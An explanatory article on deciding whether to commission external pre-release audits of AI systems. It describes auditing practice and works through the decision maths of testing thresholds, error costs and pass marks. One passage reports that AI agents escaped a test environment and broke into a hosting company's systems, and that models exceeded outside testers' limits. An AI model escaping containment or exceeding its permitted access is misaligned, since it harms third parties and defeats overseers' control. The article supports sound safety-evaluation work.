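# When to Commission External Audits of AI Systems Before Release

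## What is an external audit before release, and who decides to have one?

An external audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a test or review of the system, or of its developer's safety practices, by people outside the company. If it happens before release, its findings can affect whether the public gets the system, and in what form. The practice is new. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates the company's use of outside testers to the launch of its model GPT-4 in 2023. An audit costs money and takes time, and auditors can be wrong, so somebody has to decide in each case whether to have one.

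The word "audit" has no settled meaning in the field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for rigorous outside work, with deep access to a company's non-public information, that checks whether the company's safety claims are true and evaluates the quality of its systems and practices. At the end of 2025, the paper found early pieces of this kind of auditing but no mature example. In public debate, the word also covers much lighter work, even a few days of questioning a model over the internet. The wider sense is more practical for a release decision, because a developer with a launch date has to choose among the kinds of scrutiny it can get.

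### What auditors examine

Most outside work so far has examined models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the basic procedure as giving the system a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what the model can do, for instance in virology or hacking. Behavioural tests examine what it tends to do, such as lying or taking actions nobody assigned to it. In safeguard tests, people try to get past the model's refusals with the methods a criminal would use.

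A bad result on one of these does not necessarily mean the product is dangerous. To find the upper limit of a capability, testers often want a version of the model without its safeguards, and OpenAI reports giving biology and cybersecurity testers versions with and without them. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It had access to the final version, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before its answer. A high score from the unprotected version shows what the model could do for someone who had defeated the safeguards. The danger of the released product also depends on how well those safeguards work and who gets access.

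An audit can also examine a company's practices. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the model from the technical systems around it (access controls, logging, monitoring, protection against theft) and from governance, meaning who can block a release and how a warning reaches the board. In its comparison, findings about the model give the most direct evidence on dangerous capabilities but go out of date fastest, because attackers invent new tricks and developers change the model. Findings about governance last longer and cost less to obtain, but they bear only indirectly on any one release.

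The reason to examine the company is that a model can do damage without being released, if staff misuse it or someone steals it. Yet Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of safety culture at a frontier developer (one that builds the most capable general-purpose systems). More than 100 researchers and practitioners have since signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls on companies to let outsiders assess their systems, any serious incidents, and their training, deployment and oversight practices. For a single release, testing the model matters most. Reviewing the company's practices helps mainly by showing how far to trust the developer's own evidence, and so how worried to be before any outside test begins.

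### Inside and outside the company

Developers also test their own models, with far more staff and computing power than outsiders have. A company may have an internal audit department, which checks the other departments' work and reports directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues point out that listed companies and financial firms routinely have one, and that an internal auditor can in principle see everything, which an outsider seldom can.

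Insiders lack distance from the system they are checking. Colleagues share assumptions, so if one of them overlooks a flaw, the others may too. They also work for a company that wants the product on sale, and Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early. An outsider avoids some of this, but how much depends on what the developer has hired the outsider to do.

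The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes three functions of external assessment. In "confirmation", outsiders check whether the developer's own tests were sound. In "robustness", they apply methods they choose themselves. In "supplementation", they provide expertise or labour that the developer is short of. OpenAI chose confirmation for gpt-oss, a model it planned to let anyone download. The worry was that somebody might retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks, and few organisations outside the big laboratories could run the experiments needed to find out. So outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's methods and results, and OpenAI says it changed its procedure on their advice. Such a review costs less than repeating the tests, but a review of methods cannot catch mistakes made while running them. Supplementation is the weakest check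 of the three because it provides no second opinion, though it may well improve the developer's test.

### Who audits, and who asks for it

Few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are probably a few hundred full-time specialists in frontier AI, most of them in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. Besides METR, the non-profits include Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and SecureBio, which tests biological capabilities. The firms include Irregular, a specialist in cyber-attack skills, and Gray Swan, which tries to break safeguards. The main government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

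One release can involve several external audits. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it gave early versions of its o3 model to the American and British government institutes before release. The American institute tested cyber and biological capabilities, and the British institute's tests included cyber and chemical capabilities.

People disagree about whether governments should do most of this auditing themselves. Brundage and colleagues think they shouldn't, because public agencies struggle to hire and keep specialists and to match the industry's pace, and because it is unwise to give one institution all the oversight. They would have private auditors do the work while governments set minimum standards and punish negligence, roughly as in financial auditing. Several members of the group work for organisations that would get that business. They concede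 that private auditing could deteriorate into a show without public supervision, and they cite Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

At present the developer nearly always decides whether an audit happens. It chooses the auditor, grants access and negotiates the terms. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. It also requires assessors to submit publications for its approval. METR opened its post on GPT-5.6 Sol with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

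Regulators, customers and insurers cannot examine a system in depth without the developer's cooperation, but they can press the developer to agree to an audit. A regulator may make an audit a condition of release, and according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. A customer can refuse to buy an unaudited system, which is why Brundage and colleagues urge governments to write audits into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence. An insurer can refuse to cover an unaudited system or charge more to do so. Some insurers already exclude harms from AI because they cannot price them, and under one proposed underwriting standard, insurers would consider whether a system has passed an audit.

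External audits became a pressing issue in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists this incident among the causes of the new demand for oversight. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had also gone beyond the intended limits of tests run by two outside partners. Leading companies pledged outside assessment in a White House accord in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI had signed up four assessors, on terms that look much more restrictive than its chief executive had promised.

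### Three options and two questions

Regardless of who commissions the audit, there are three options before a release: release the system now, hold it now, or test it first, then release it if it passes and hold it if the test flags it. Holding means repairing the system, restricting it to certain users, or dropping it.

In practice, developers go through this process more than once. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before the decision on release. The cycle can do good. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then dealt with them. But the third option requires a developer to be willing to act on the findings. A developer that will launch whatever the testers find has chosen to release now,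 even if it also commissions an audit.

People often confuse whether a system is safe enough to release with whether more evidence is worth buying. The release decision depends on how likely serious harm is, how bad it would be, and what would be lost by waiting. Whether to buy more evidence depends on whether any result could change that decision, and on how much the evidence would cost.

A developer's confidence or doubt about a system's safety is not by itself a reason for or against an audit. A developer may reasonably judge a system safe enough on current evidence and still commission a test, because a flag would prevent a serious mistake. Another may be very unsure about its system and still be right to refuse the only available test, if the test is so weak that neither a pass nor a flag would change what the developer does next. It may then have to hold back the system, but that is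 a separate decision.

### Reading a test result

Judging whether a result should change a decision requires a few terms from medical testing and statistics. The prior, *p*, is the decision-maker's probability, before the test, that the system would cause serious harm if released. Sensitivity, *s*, is the probability that the test flags a dangerous system, and specificity, *c*, is the probability that it passes a safe one. The test therefore passes a dangerous system (a miss, or false negative) with probability 1 − *s* and flags a safe one (a false alarm, or false positive) with probability 1 − *c*.

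Real tests produce scores and transcripts, and rarely a clear pass or fail. Brundage and colleagues complain that the criteria for passing are often left implicit. Someone has to decide which results would count as a flag before anyone can say that a test has raised one.

In a hypothetical example, with figures invented for easy arithmetic, 1,000 systems await release and 50 of them would cause serious harm. The prior for a system picked at random is therefore 0.05. The test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

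| | Test flags it | Test passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Safe | 95 (false alarms) | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The test catches 40 of the 50 dangerous systems, but it also flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. A flagged system therefore has a 40 in 135 chance of being dangerous, or about 30 per cent. The test flags a much smaller share of safe systems than of dangerous ones, but there are so many more safe systems that they make up most of those flagged. People often hear that the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly conclude that a flagged system is 80 per cent likely to be dangerous.

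The same results follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

- P(dangerous, given a flag) = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)] = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30
- P(dangerous, given a pass) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*] = 0.01 / 0.865 ≈ 0.012

For a single new model, the prior is a judgement that reasonable people will dispute. The formulas still apply, but their results depend heavily on that judgement. If half of the 1,000 hypothetical systems were dangerous, 89 per cent of those flagged by the same test would be dangerous, as would 18 per cent of those it passed.

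Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge the test. The test in the table is right for 895 of 1,000 systems. Passing every system would be right for 950, even though it would let all 50 dangerous ones through.

The remaining 865 systems pass, and 10 of them are dangerous. A pass therefore lowers the probability of serious harm from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, though even 1.2 per cent might be too high if the harm were grave enough. The probability falls only because the test is more likely to flag a dangerous system than a safe one. If the test had flagged only 5 of the 50 dangerous systems, the same 10 per cent rate as for safe ones, 900 systems would have passed, including 45 dangerous ones, and the probability of harm after a pass would still be 5 per cent.

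## When is a test worth more than it costs?

To judge whether a 1.2 per cent chance of serious harm is low enough for release, the decision-maker has to estimate numerically how good or bad the possible outcomes would be, as well as how likely the harm is.

### The release threshold

Suppose that releasing a safe system brings a gain of *B* and releasing a dangerous one brings a loss of *L*, both in the same unit, such as millions of dollars. Holding counts as 0. It is the baseline, so *B* has to include everything the decision-maker gives up by holding, such as revenue. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For releasing without a test, it is:

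(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

This falls as *p* rises, and it reaches 0, the value of holding, at the release threshold:

*p** = *B* / (*B* + *L*)

Below *p** releasing is better than holding, and above it holding is better.

If *B* = 100 and *L* = 1,900 (figures invented for easy arithmetic), the threshold is 100 / 2,000, or 5 per cent. One dangerous release cancels the gains from 19 safe ones, so a developer breaks even when one system in 20 is dangerous.

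*L* has to be the loss from a dangerous system, not the average loss over all releases, including the safe ones. With a prior of 5 per cent, that average is 95, and putting it into the formula would give a threshold of 51 per cent, because the calculation would count the small probability of harm twice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns of a similar error in medicine. Doctors sometimes define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot, so the same harm enters both the probability and the loss.

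### What testing first is worth

A test costs *k*, which covers fees and delay, and the developer pays it whatever the result. If the developer then releases the system on a pass and holds it on a flag, there are four possible outcomes:

- A safe system passes, with probability (1 − *p*)*c*, and the developer gains *B*.
- A safe system raises a false alarm, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*), and the developer holds it, for 0.
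- A dangerous system passes, with probability *p*(1 − *s*), and the developer loses *L*.
- The test flags a dangerous system, with probability *ps*, and the developer holds it, for 0.

Added up, less the cost of the test, these give the expected value of testing:

(1 − *p*)*cB* − *p*(1 − *s*)*L* − *k*

The example uses the earlier test (sensitivity 0.8, specificity 0.9) and sets *k* at 2. If a model earned its 100 evenly over a year before a successor replaced it, a week's delay would cost about 1.9, so a *k* of 2 covers about a week of testing and very small fees.

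At a prior of 5 per cent, testing is worth 85.5 − 19 − 2 = 64.5, while releasing and holding are each worth 0. Counting across the 1,000 hypothetical systems gives the same result. If the developer released them all, the 950 safe ones would bring in 95,000 and the 50 dangerous ones would lose 95,000. If it tested them all, it would gain 85,500 from the 855 safe systems that passed, lose 19,000 on the 10 dangerous ones that also passed, and spend 2,000 on tests. That leaves 64,500, or 64.5 per system.

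The test is worth so much because its result determines what the developer should do. A system that passes has a 1.2 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is well below the threshold, while a flagged system has a 29.6 per cent chance, which is well above it. Without a result, the developer would have to treat all the systems alike.

The calculation slightly understates the value of testing because it counts holding the system back as 0 even after a test flags it. Testers can often identify the fault, and a developer that repairs it may recover much of *B*.

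### The testing range

A developer has little to gain from a test if it is almost certain that its system is safe or almost certain that its system is dangerous. The formulas give the levels of certainty at which a test stops being worth its cost.

Compared with releasing untested, testing avoids the loss *L* whenever it catches a dangerous system, which happens with probability *ps*. It gives up *B* whenever it raises a false alarm, and it costs *k*. Testing is therefore better than releasing when *psL* is greater than (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*B* + *k*, which means when:

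*p* > [(1 − *c*)*B* + *k*] / [*sL* + (1 − *c*)*B*]

Compared with holding, testing gains *B* whenever a safe system passes, but it lets some dangerous ones through. It is better than holding when (1 − *p*)*cB* is greater than *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + *k*, which means when:

*p* < [*cB* − *k*] / [*cB* + (1 − *s*)*L*]

In the example, the testing range runs from a lower limit of 12 / 1,530, or about 0.8 per cent, to an upper limit of 88 / 470, or about 18.7 per cent. The table gives the expected value of each option for several priors.

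| Prior | Release untested | Hold untested | Test first | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90 | 0 | 85.7 | Release |
| 1% | 80 | 0 | 83.3 | Test |
| 2% | 60 | 0 | 78.6 | Test |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | Test |
| 10% | −100 | 0 | 41 | Test |
| 20% | −300 | 0 | −6 | Hold |

The value of a test is its advantage over the best option without one, and that advantage is greatest at the release threshold. When the prior probability that a system is unsafe is 1 per cent, testing improves on releasing by only 3.3. At the threshold of 5 per cent, it improves on both releasing and holding by 64.5, and at 10 per cent it improves on holding by 41. Testing has its highest expected value when the prior is low, but this is because a system that is probably safe is worth more under any policy that might release it.

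The same calculation gives the longest delay worth accepting. At a prior of 5 per cent, the test is worth 66.5 before costs, so a developer could accept a delay of about eight months and be no worse off than without the test. At a prior of 1 per cent, the test is worth 5.3 before costs, which justifies a delay of less than three weeks. A two-month audit could therefore be worthwhile for one model but not for another, even if both have the same *B* and *L* and the auditor is equally good in both cases.

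As the cost *k* rises, the testing range shrinks from both ends. When *k* is 20, the range runs from 2 to 14.9 per cent. When *k* is 66.5, it narrows to a single point at 5 per cent, and at any higher cost no prior justifies the test. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, which applies the method to clinics in rural Burkina Faso, calls this limit the "maximal test cost".

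### Where the method comes from

The two limits come from medicine. A doctor who suspects a disease can also leave the patient untreated, treat at once, or test and decide based on the result. In 1975, two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of testing. If the probability is below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment, and if it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two.

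Treating a patient corresponds to holding a system, since both precautions are wasted if nothing is wrong. Pauker and Kassirer counted the risks of the test itself, because some medical tests injure patients. Any harm done by testing an AI system can likewise go into *k* in the release calculation, at least if the harm is small and temporary.

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces part of this calculation to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1884 calculated the average profit from tornado forecasts. He added up the gains from correct warnings and subtracted the losses from false ones. The release calculation compares testing with releasing in the same way. Peirce left out places where tornadoes are so likely that people would take precautions without a forecast, so his calculation had no upper limit on the probability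 at which a forecast is worth using. Böttcher and Felder include both the lower and upper limits, as well as the costs of testing. Their formulas match the ones above when treatment is replaced by holding the release, and they also show that a test has the greatest advantage at the threshold.

### Can free information do harm?

At a prior of 0.5 per cent, the test in the example is not worth its price of 2. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a free test, however poor, cannot leave a developer worse off if the developer acts alone and uses the result rationally.

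The test sorts the 1,000 systems into two groups, flagged and passed, and the developer chooses the better action for each group. It could still treat both groups the way it would have treated all the systems without a test, so choosing separately can't lower the expected total. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to letting every American state have the tax system that maximises its residents' income. Total income must then be at least as high as under the best single national system. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's algebraic proof and adds that there is a gain only if at least one possible result would change what the decision-maker does.

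A graph of value against the probability of danger also shows what a test is worth. Releasing is a straight line that slopes down, and holding is a flat line at 0. Without a test, the value of the best choice follows whichever line is higher, so it falls to 0 at 5 per cent and stays there. A test replaces the prior of 5 per cent with either 1.2 or 29.6 per cent, which average 5 per cent when weighted by how often each result occurs. The best choice is worth about 77 at 1.2 per cent and 0 at 29.6 per cent, for a weighted average of 66.5, compared with 0 at the prior. Because the graph bends upwards, such an average can never lie below it. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) uses this property, convexity, to show in one line that the value of information is never negative. If both probabilities fall on the same side of the bend, the average lies exactly on the graph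 and the test is worth nothing.

Others reached the result before Good. Torsell finds the same idea in an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and in a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) treats Good's result as a simple case of a broader theorem by the mathematician David Blackwell. Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. Any test meets this condition compared with no test, because one can ignore the result.

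Decision analysts turned to the expected gain from learning something before choosing to put a price on information, which the theorem does not do. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* credits Ronald Howard (1967) with defining the value of information as a "buying price", the most one should pay to learn it. In the example, 66.5 is the buying price for a developer that cares only about the average outcome. A developer that could not survive a loss of 1,900 would have to weigh that outcome more heavily.

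### What the theorem assumes

Good's result holds only if information is free in every sense. Ahmed and Salow list money, time and lost opportunities among the factors it leaves out. If an audit has no fee but delays a launch, the delay still belongs in *k*.

The test must also not change what it examines. A tester might damage the system or leak a dangerous method while examining it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) states a related condition, that the decision-maker's actions must not alter the probabilities of the possible states of the world. This condition often fails when other people respond to what the decision-maker does. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in 1984 that extra information can then lower a person's expected value. For example, a rival that saw a developer stop for testing might rush out its own less careful product, a case the theorem does not cover.

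The decision-maker must also use the result rationally. At a prior of 0.5 per cent, a flag raises the probability of danger to only 3.9 per cent. That is still below the 5 per cent threshold, so the rational response is to release the system anyway. Few companies would dare to, since the public might find out that an outside auditor had flagged it. A company that held every flagged system would lose about 2.4 per system compared with releasing them all, even if the tests were free. The loss would come from the rule rather than the information, but a developer that knows it will have to follow such a rule should include the loss when deciding whether to commission the test.

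If the developer would release the system whatever the result, the value of the test is −*k*.

Ahmed and Salow think the theorem can fail even for someone who reasons well, if the evidence is blurred. They imagine a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. An observer can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If it points to 53, the observer can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those three are even, so looking at the clock supports the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even. The same happens wherever the hand points, so someone betting on odd or even would do better not to look.

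The example is contentious because it requires that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what their evidence is, but it has a practical lesson for audits. Ahmed and Salow recommend making one's action depend on the answer to a question, and they defend looking first only where it is a way of doing that. A developer can follow this advice by agreeing with the auditor beforehand on which results count as a flag and what it will do in response. If they argue over what the transcripts mean only after seeing them, the result may be too vague for the theorem to apply.

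Even when all the conditions hold, a test is beneficial only on average. A developer whose harmless product is among the 95 false alarms would have been better off without the test, even though commissioning it was the right decision.

### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

A serious objection is that nobody knows *p* or *L* for a new AI model. A doctor can look up how common a disease is among patients of a certain age, but there is no such record for an unreleased model, and some of the losses people fear have never happened. On this view, the formulas only make guesses look precise.

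The objection is right about the figures, but medicine is less different than it appears. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to set the threshold for treatment, which also varies with how individual doctors and patients weigh risks and benefits. Such judgements made a large difference in the malaria study. It put the threshold for treating a child at a 0.3 per cent probability of malaria when it counted only deaths from the disease and its treatment. When it included costs, the threshold rose to 1.1 per cent with a high monetary value on each death averted and 5.4 per cent with a low one. For adults, including costs raised the threshold from 7.1 to 52.5 per cent, even with the high value.

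A developer also cannot avoid the problem by refusing to estimate the probability of danger. If the example's other figures were right, releasing a system untested would make sense only if the developer thought that probability was below 0.8 per cent. A developer that releases without testing has in effect made that judgement.

A more useful question is how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. Somebody whose best guess is 5 per cent should test, even if the true figure is a sixth of that or three and a half times as high. Two colleagues who put the danger at 3 and 8 per cent should both choose to test, although they would disagree about releasing the system if no test were available, because the threshold for that decision lies between their estimates. In this example, the exact value of *p* matters less when a test is available.

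We can also find the range of *L* for which a test is worth using. Böttcher and Felder describe a method for this, decision-curve analysis, which keeps the probability fixed and varies the costs and benefits. With the prior at 5 per cent and the other figures unchanged, testing is the best option for any *L* between about 290 and 8,350. People who disagree over whether a dangerous release would be 5 or 50 times as bad as a safe one is good can therefore still agree to test.

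Uncertainty about both quantities at once is harder to deal with. In the next table, *B* stays at 100 and the test is the same, but the loss varies.

| Loss from a dangerous release (*L*) | Release threshold | Testing range |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16.7% | 2.9% to 46.3% |
| 1,900 | 5% | 0.8% to 18.7% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.15% to 4.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.015% to 0.44% |

If *L* could be anything from 500 to 10,000, testing is the best choice across the whole range only when the prior is between 2.9 and 4.2 per cent. If *L* could be anything from 500 to 100,000, no prior makes testing best across the whole range. At a prior of 3 per cent, for example, testing is best if *L* is 500, but holding without a test is best if *L* is 100,000.

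When a danger is unlikely but very large, a decision-maker needs only a rough estimate of *pL*, the expected loss from releasing the system untested, and not separate estimates of *p* and *L*. In the two bottom rows, multiplying the ends of the testing range by *L* gives almost the same pair of numbers, about 15 and somewhat over 400. With a gain of 100 at stake, testing is therefore right if the expected loss is between about 15 and about 400. That range is wide, but estimates of the risk of a catastrophe can differ by much more.

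When the plausible range for *p* is too wide, the calculation no longer identifies one best option. Manski (2013), in *Diagnostic testing and treatment under ambiguity*, argues that doctors with partial knowledge are usually in this position, and that their choice should then also depend on the criterion they adopt. Suppose a developer can say only that *p* lies between 0.1 and 30 per cent, with the original *L* of 1,900. At worst, releasing untested is worth −500, testing −53 and holding 0, so a developer that wants the best worst case should hold. Another common criterion is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded. The largest possible regret is 500 for releasing, 98 for holding and 53 for testing, so a developer using this criterion should test. Both criteria are defensible, and both rule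 out releasing untested.

Many people also dislike unknown probabilities for their own sake, and would pay to avoid a gamble whose odds nobody can state. According to *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, a doctor with this attitude finds testing more attractive if the alternative is no treatment, and less attractive if the alternative is treatment. Likewise, a developer that can't estimate the probability of danger precisely should be more willing to test if it is inclined to release the system, and less willing if it is inclined to hold it back, since a test might lead it to release a system it still doesn't understand.

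All these ranges assume that the test's sensitivity and specificity are known and fixed. But when a test produces a score, the tester can choose how high it must be to count as a flag, which changes both. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that ignoring this choice leads to too little testing, because the best cut-off depends on the prior.

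## How do missed dangers and false alarms change the decision?

Lowering the score needed to flag a system catches more dangerous systems but also stops more safe ones. In the running example, a miss loses 1,900, while a false alarm gives up only 100. But a miss can happen only if the system is dangerous, and most systems may be safe.

### What each error costs

A test that never erred would be worth (1 − *p*)*B* before its own cost, because the developer would release every safe system and hold every dangerous one. A real test falls short of that by:

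*p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*B*

The first term is the expected loss from misses, and the second is the expected loss from false alarms. At a prior of 5 per cent, they are 19 and 9.5. Subtracting both from 95, the value of a perfect test, gives the 66.5 calculated earlier.

Each unit of miss rate therefore adds *pL* to the expected loss, and each unit of false-alarm rate adds (1 − *p*)*B*. If the prior *p* is 5 per cent, raising either error rate by ten percentage points adds 9.5. If it is 10 per cent, the same increase adds 19 for misses and 9 for false alarms. If it is 2 per cent, the increase adds more for false alarms (9.8) than for misses (3.8).

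Misses and false alarms matter equally at the release threshold, where a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm but safe systems are 19 times as common as dangerous ones. Misses matter more when the probability of danger is above the threshold. A developer about to release a system is below it, so false alarms matter more, though a cautious person might expect the opposite. When nearly all systems are safe, even a small false-alarm rate stops many good products for each danger the test catches.

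Grieve (2024) recalls in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* that in 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson considered Laplace's question of how many votes a court should need to convict. They argued that whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends on the consequences, such as whether the penalty is death or a fine. Yet clinical trials usually fix the false-positive rate at 5 per cent and aim for a false-negative rate of 10 or 20 per cent, whatever the disease. Grieve calls these figures arbitrary and prefers to minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates, an idea he traces to Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley. If the weights include both the consequences of each error and the prior, that sum is the expression above.

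### Results that cannot change the decision

Suppose the prior is 10 per cent and the only available test has a sensitivity of 0.4, with the usual specificity of 0.9. A pass lowers the probability of danger to 6.9 per cent. That is still above the threshold of 5 per cent, so the developer should hold the system whether the result is a pass or a flag. The test therefore can't change the release decision, though the developer might still learn from it what to repair.

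The developer may treat a pass as permission to release. Of 1,000 such systems, 870 would pass, 60 of them dangerous. Releasing those 870 would gain 81,000 on the safe ones and lose 114,000 on the dangerous ones, and the tests would cost 2,000. That is a net loss of 35 per system across all 1,000, compared with 0 for holding them all. This false reassurance is easy to overlook because releasing every system untested would lose 100 per system, so anyone who compares the audit only with untested release will conclude that it worked.

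The likelihood ratio offers a quick way to check whether a test result can change the decision. It is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous divided by its probability if the system is safe. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A prior of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9, and the threshold of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19, so a pass can justify release only if its ratio is below 9/19, or 0.47. A pass on the weak test has a ratio of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, which is too high. With the same specificity, the test would need a sensitivity above about 57 per cent for a pass to justify release, and slightly more to repay its cost.

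At a prior of 0.5 per cent, a flag does not change the decision, because it raises the probability of danger only to the 3.9 per cent calculated earlier. Better sensitivity would hardly help, since a flag from a test that caught every dangerous system would still raise it only to 4.8 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to below about 7.6 per cent would make a flag strong enough to stop the release. An audit buyer who is almost ready to release should therefore ask first about false alarms, and one who is inclined to hold should ask first about missed dangers.

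Doctors face the same problem. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter on assessing medical technology, describes men with typical angina, which is chest pain closely linked to exertion. About 90 per cent of them have coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises the probability to 98 per cent and a normal one lowers it to 76 per cent. Most doctors would start treatment at well below 76 per cent, so neither result gives them a reason to act differently. The test is much more likely to affect treatment for a man with less typical pain, whose probability of disease before the test is about two-thirds. An abnormal result raises it to about 90 per cent and a normal one, by the same arithmetic, lowers it to 41 per cent.

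A pass is especially weak evidence of safety when misbehaviour is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful outputs at an elevated rate with the hypothesis that it does so at an acceptable rate half as high. If the elevated rate is one in 1,000 prompts, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. In the running example, that would lower a prior of 10 per cent only to 7.9 per cent, and it would take about 1,500 clean prompts to get below the threshold. If the elevated rate is one in 100, 520 clean prompts are more than enough and would lower the probability of danger to 0.8 per cent. If it is one in 100,000, the developer would need about 150,000 clean prompts, more than the 100,000 that Kaur takes as a practical limit.

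A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of skilled attackers succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by that team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate. If the team succeeded against 90 per cent of both kinds, its failure would be no evidence of safety. A testing firm's success rate in breaking models is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence a pass provides, because a buyer also needs to know how often the firm "breaks" models that are safe enough.

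### Setting the pass mark

The same comparison of odds gives the best pass mark. A result should count as a flag if its likelihood ratio is greater than:

(1 − *p*)*B* / *pL*

In the example, this threshold is 2.6 at a prior of 2 per cent, 1 at 5 per cent and 0.47 at 10 per cent. As the prior or the loss rises, weaker evidence is enough to stop a release.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* uses a graph to explain the medical version of the rule, which comes from a 1978 paper by Charles Metz. For every possible cut-off, the graph plots the share of sick patients the test detects against the share of healthy ones it wrongly labels as sick. The best cut-off is where the curve's slope equals the ratio above, with the harm of treating a healthy person replacing *B* and the benefit of treating a sick one replacing *L*. When a disease is rare or its treatment dangerous, the doctor should require a more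 extreme test result before treating.

Suppose an auditor tests a model with Kaur's 520 prompts. Assume that a dangerous model gives a harmful output on one prompt in 100, that a safe model does so on one in 200, and that the prompts are independent. A dangerous model then produces 5.2 harmful outputs on average and a safe model 2.6. The table shows what happens if the auditor flags a model after one, three, four or six harmful outputs. The last three columns give the expected value of testing, before subtracting the cost of the test, with the usual *B* and *L*.

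| Harmful outputs needed for a flag | Misses | False alarms | Value at *p* = 2% | Value at *p* = 5% | Value at *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 92.6% | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 10.8% | 48.2% | 46.7 | 39.0 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 23.7% | 26.4% | 63.2 | 47.5 | 21.3 |
| 6 | 58.1% | 4.9% | 71.2 | 35.2 | −24.7 |

The best mark is six harmful outputs at a prior of 2 per cent, four at 5 per cent and three at 10 per cent. A badly chosen mark can make a useful test worse than no test. At a prior of 2 per cent, releasing without a test is worth 60, so a developer that allowed no harmful outputs would lose most of the value of its products. At 10 per cent, a mark of six would falsely reassure the developer and lead to a loss.

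Zero tolerance makes sense when one harmful output would be enough to establish the danger. It does not make sense in this example, where a single harmful output is evidence of safety because a dangerous model would probably have produced more. Kaur distinguishes how often a model misbehaves from whether it can produce a certain output at all. If testers get a working weapon design and can reproduce it, 519 harmless answers do not cancel that finding.

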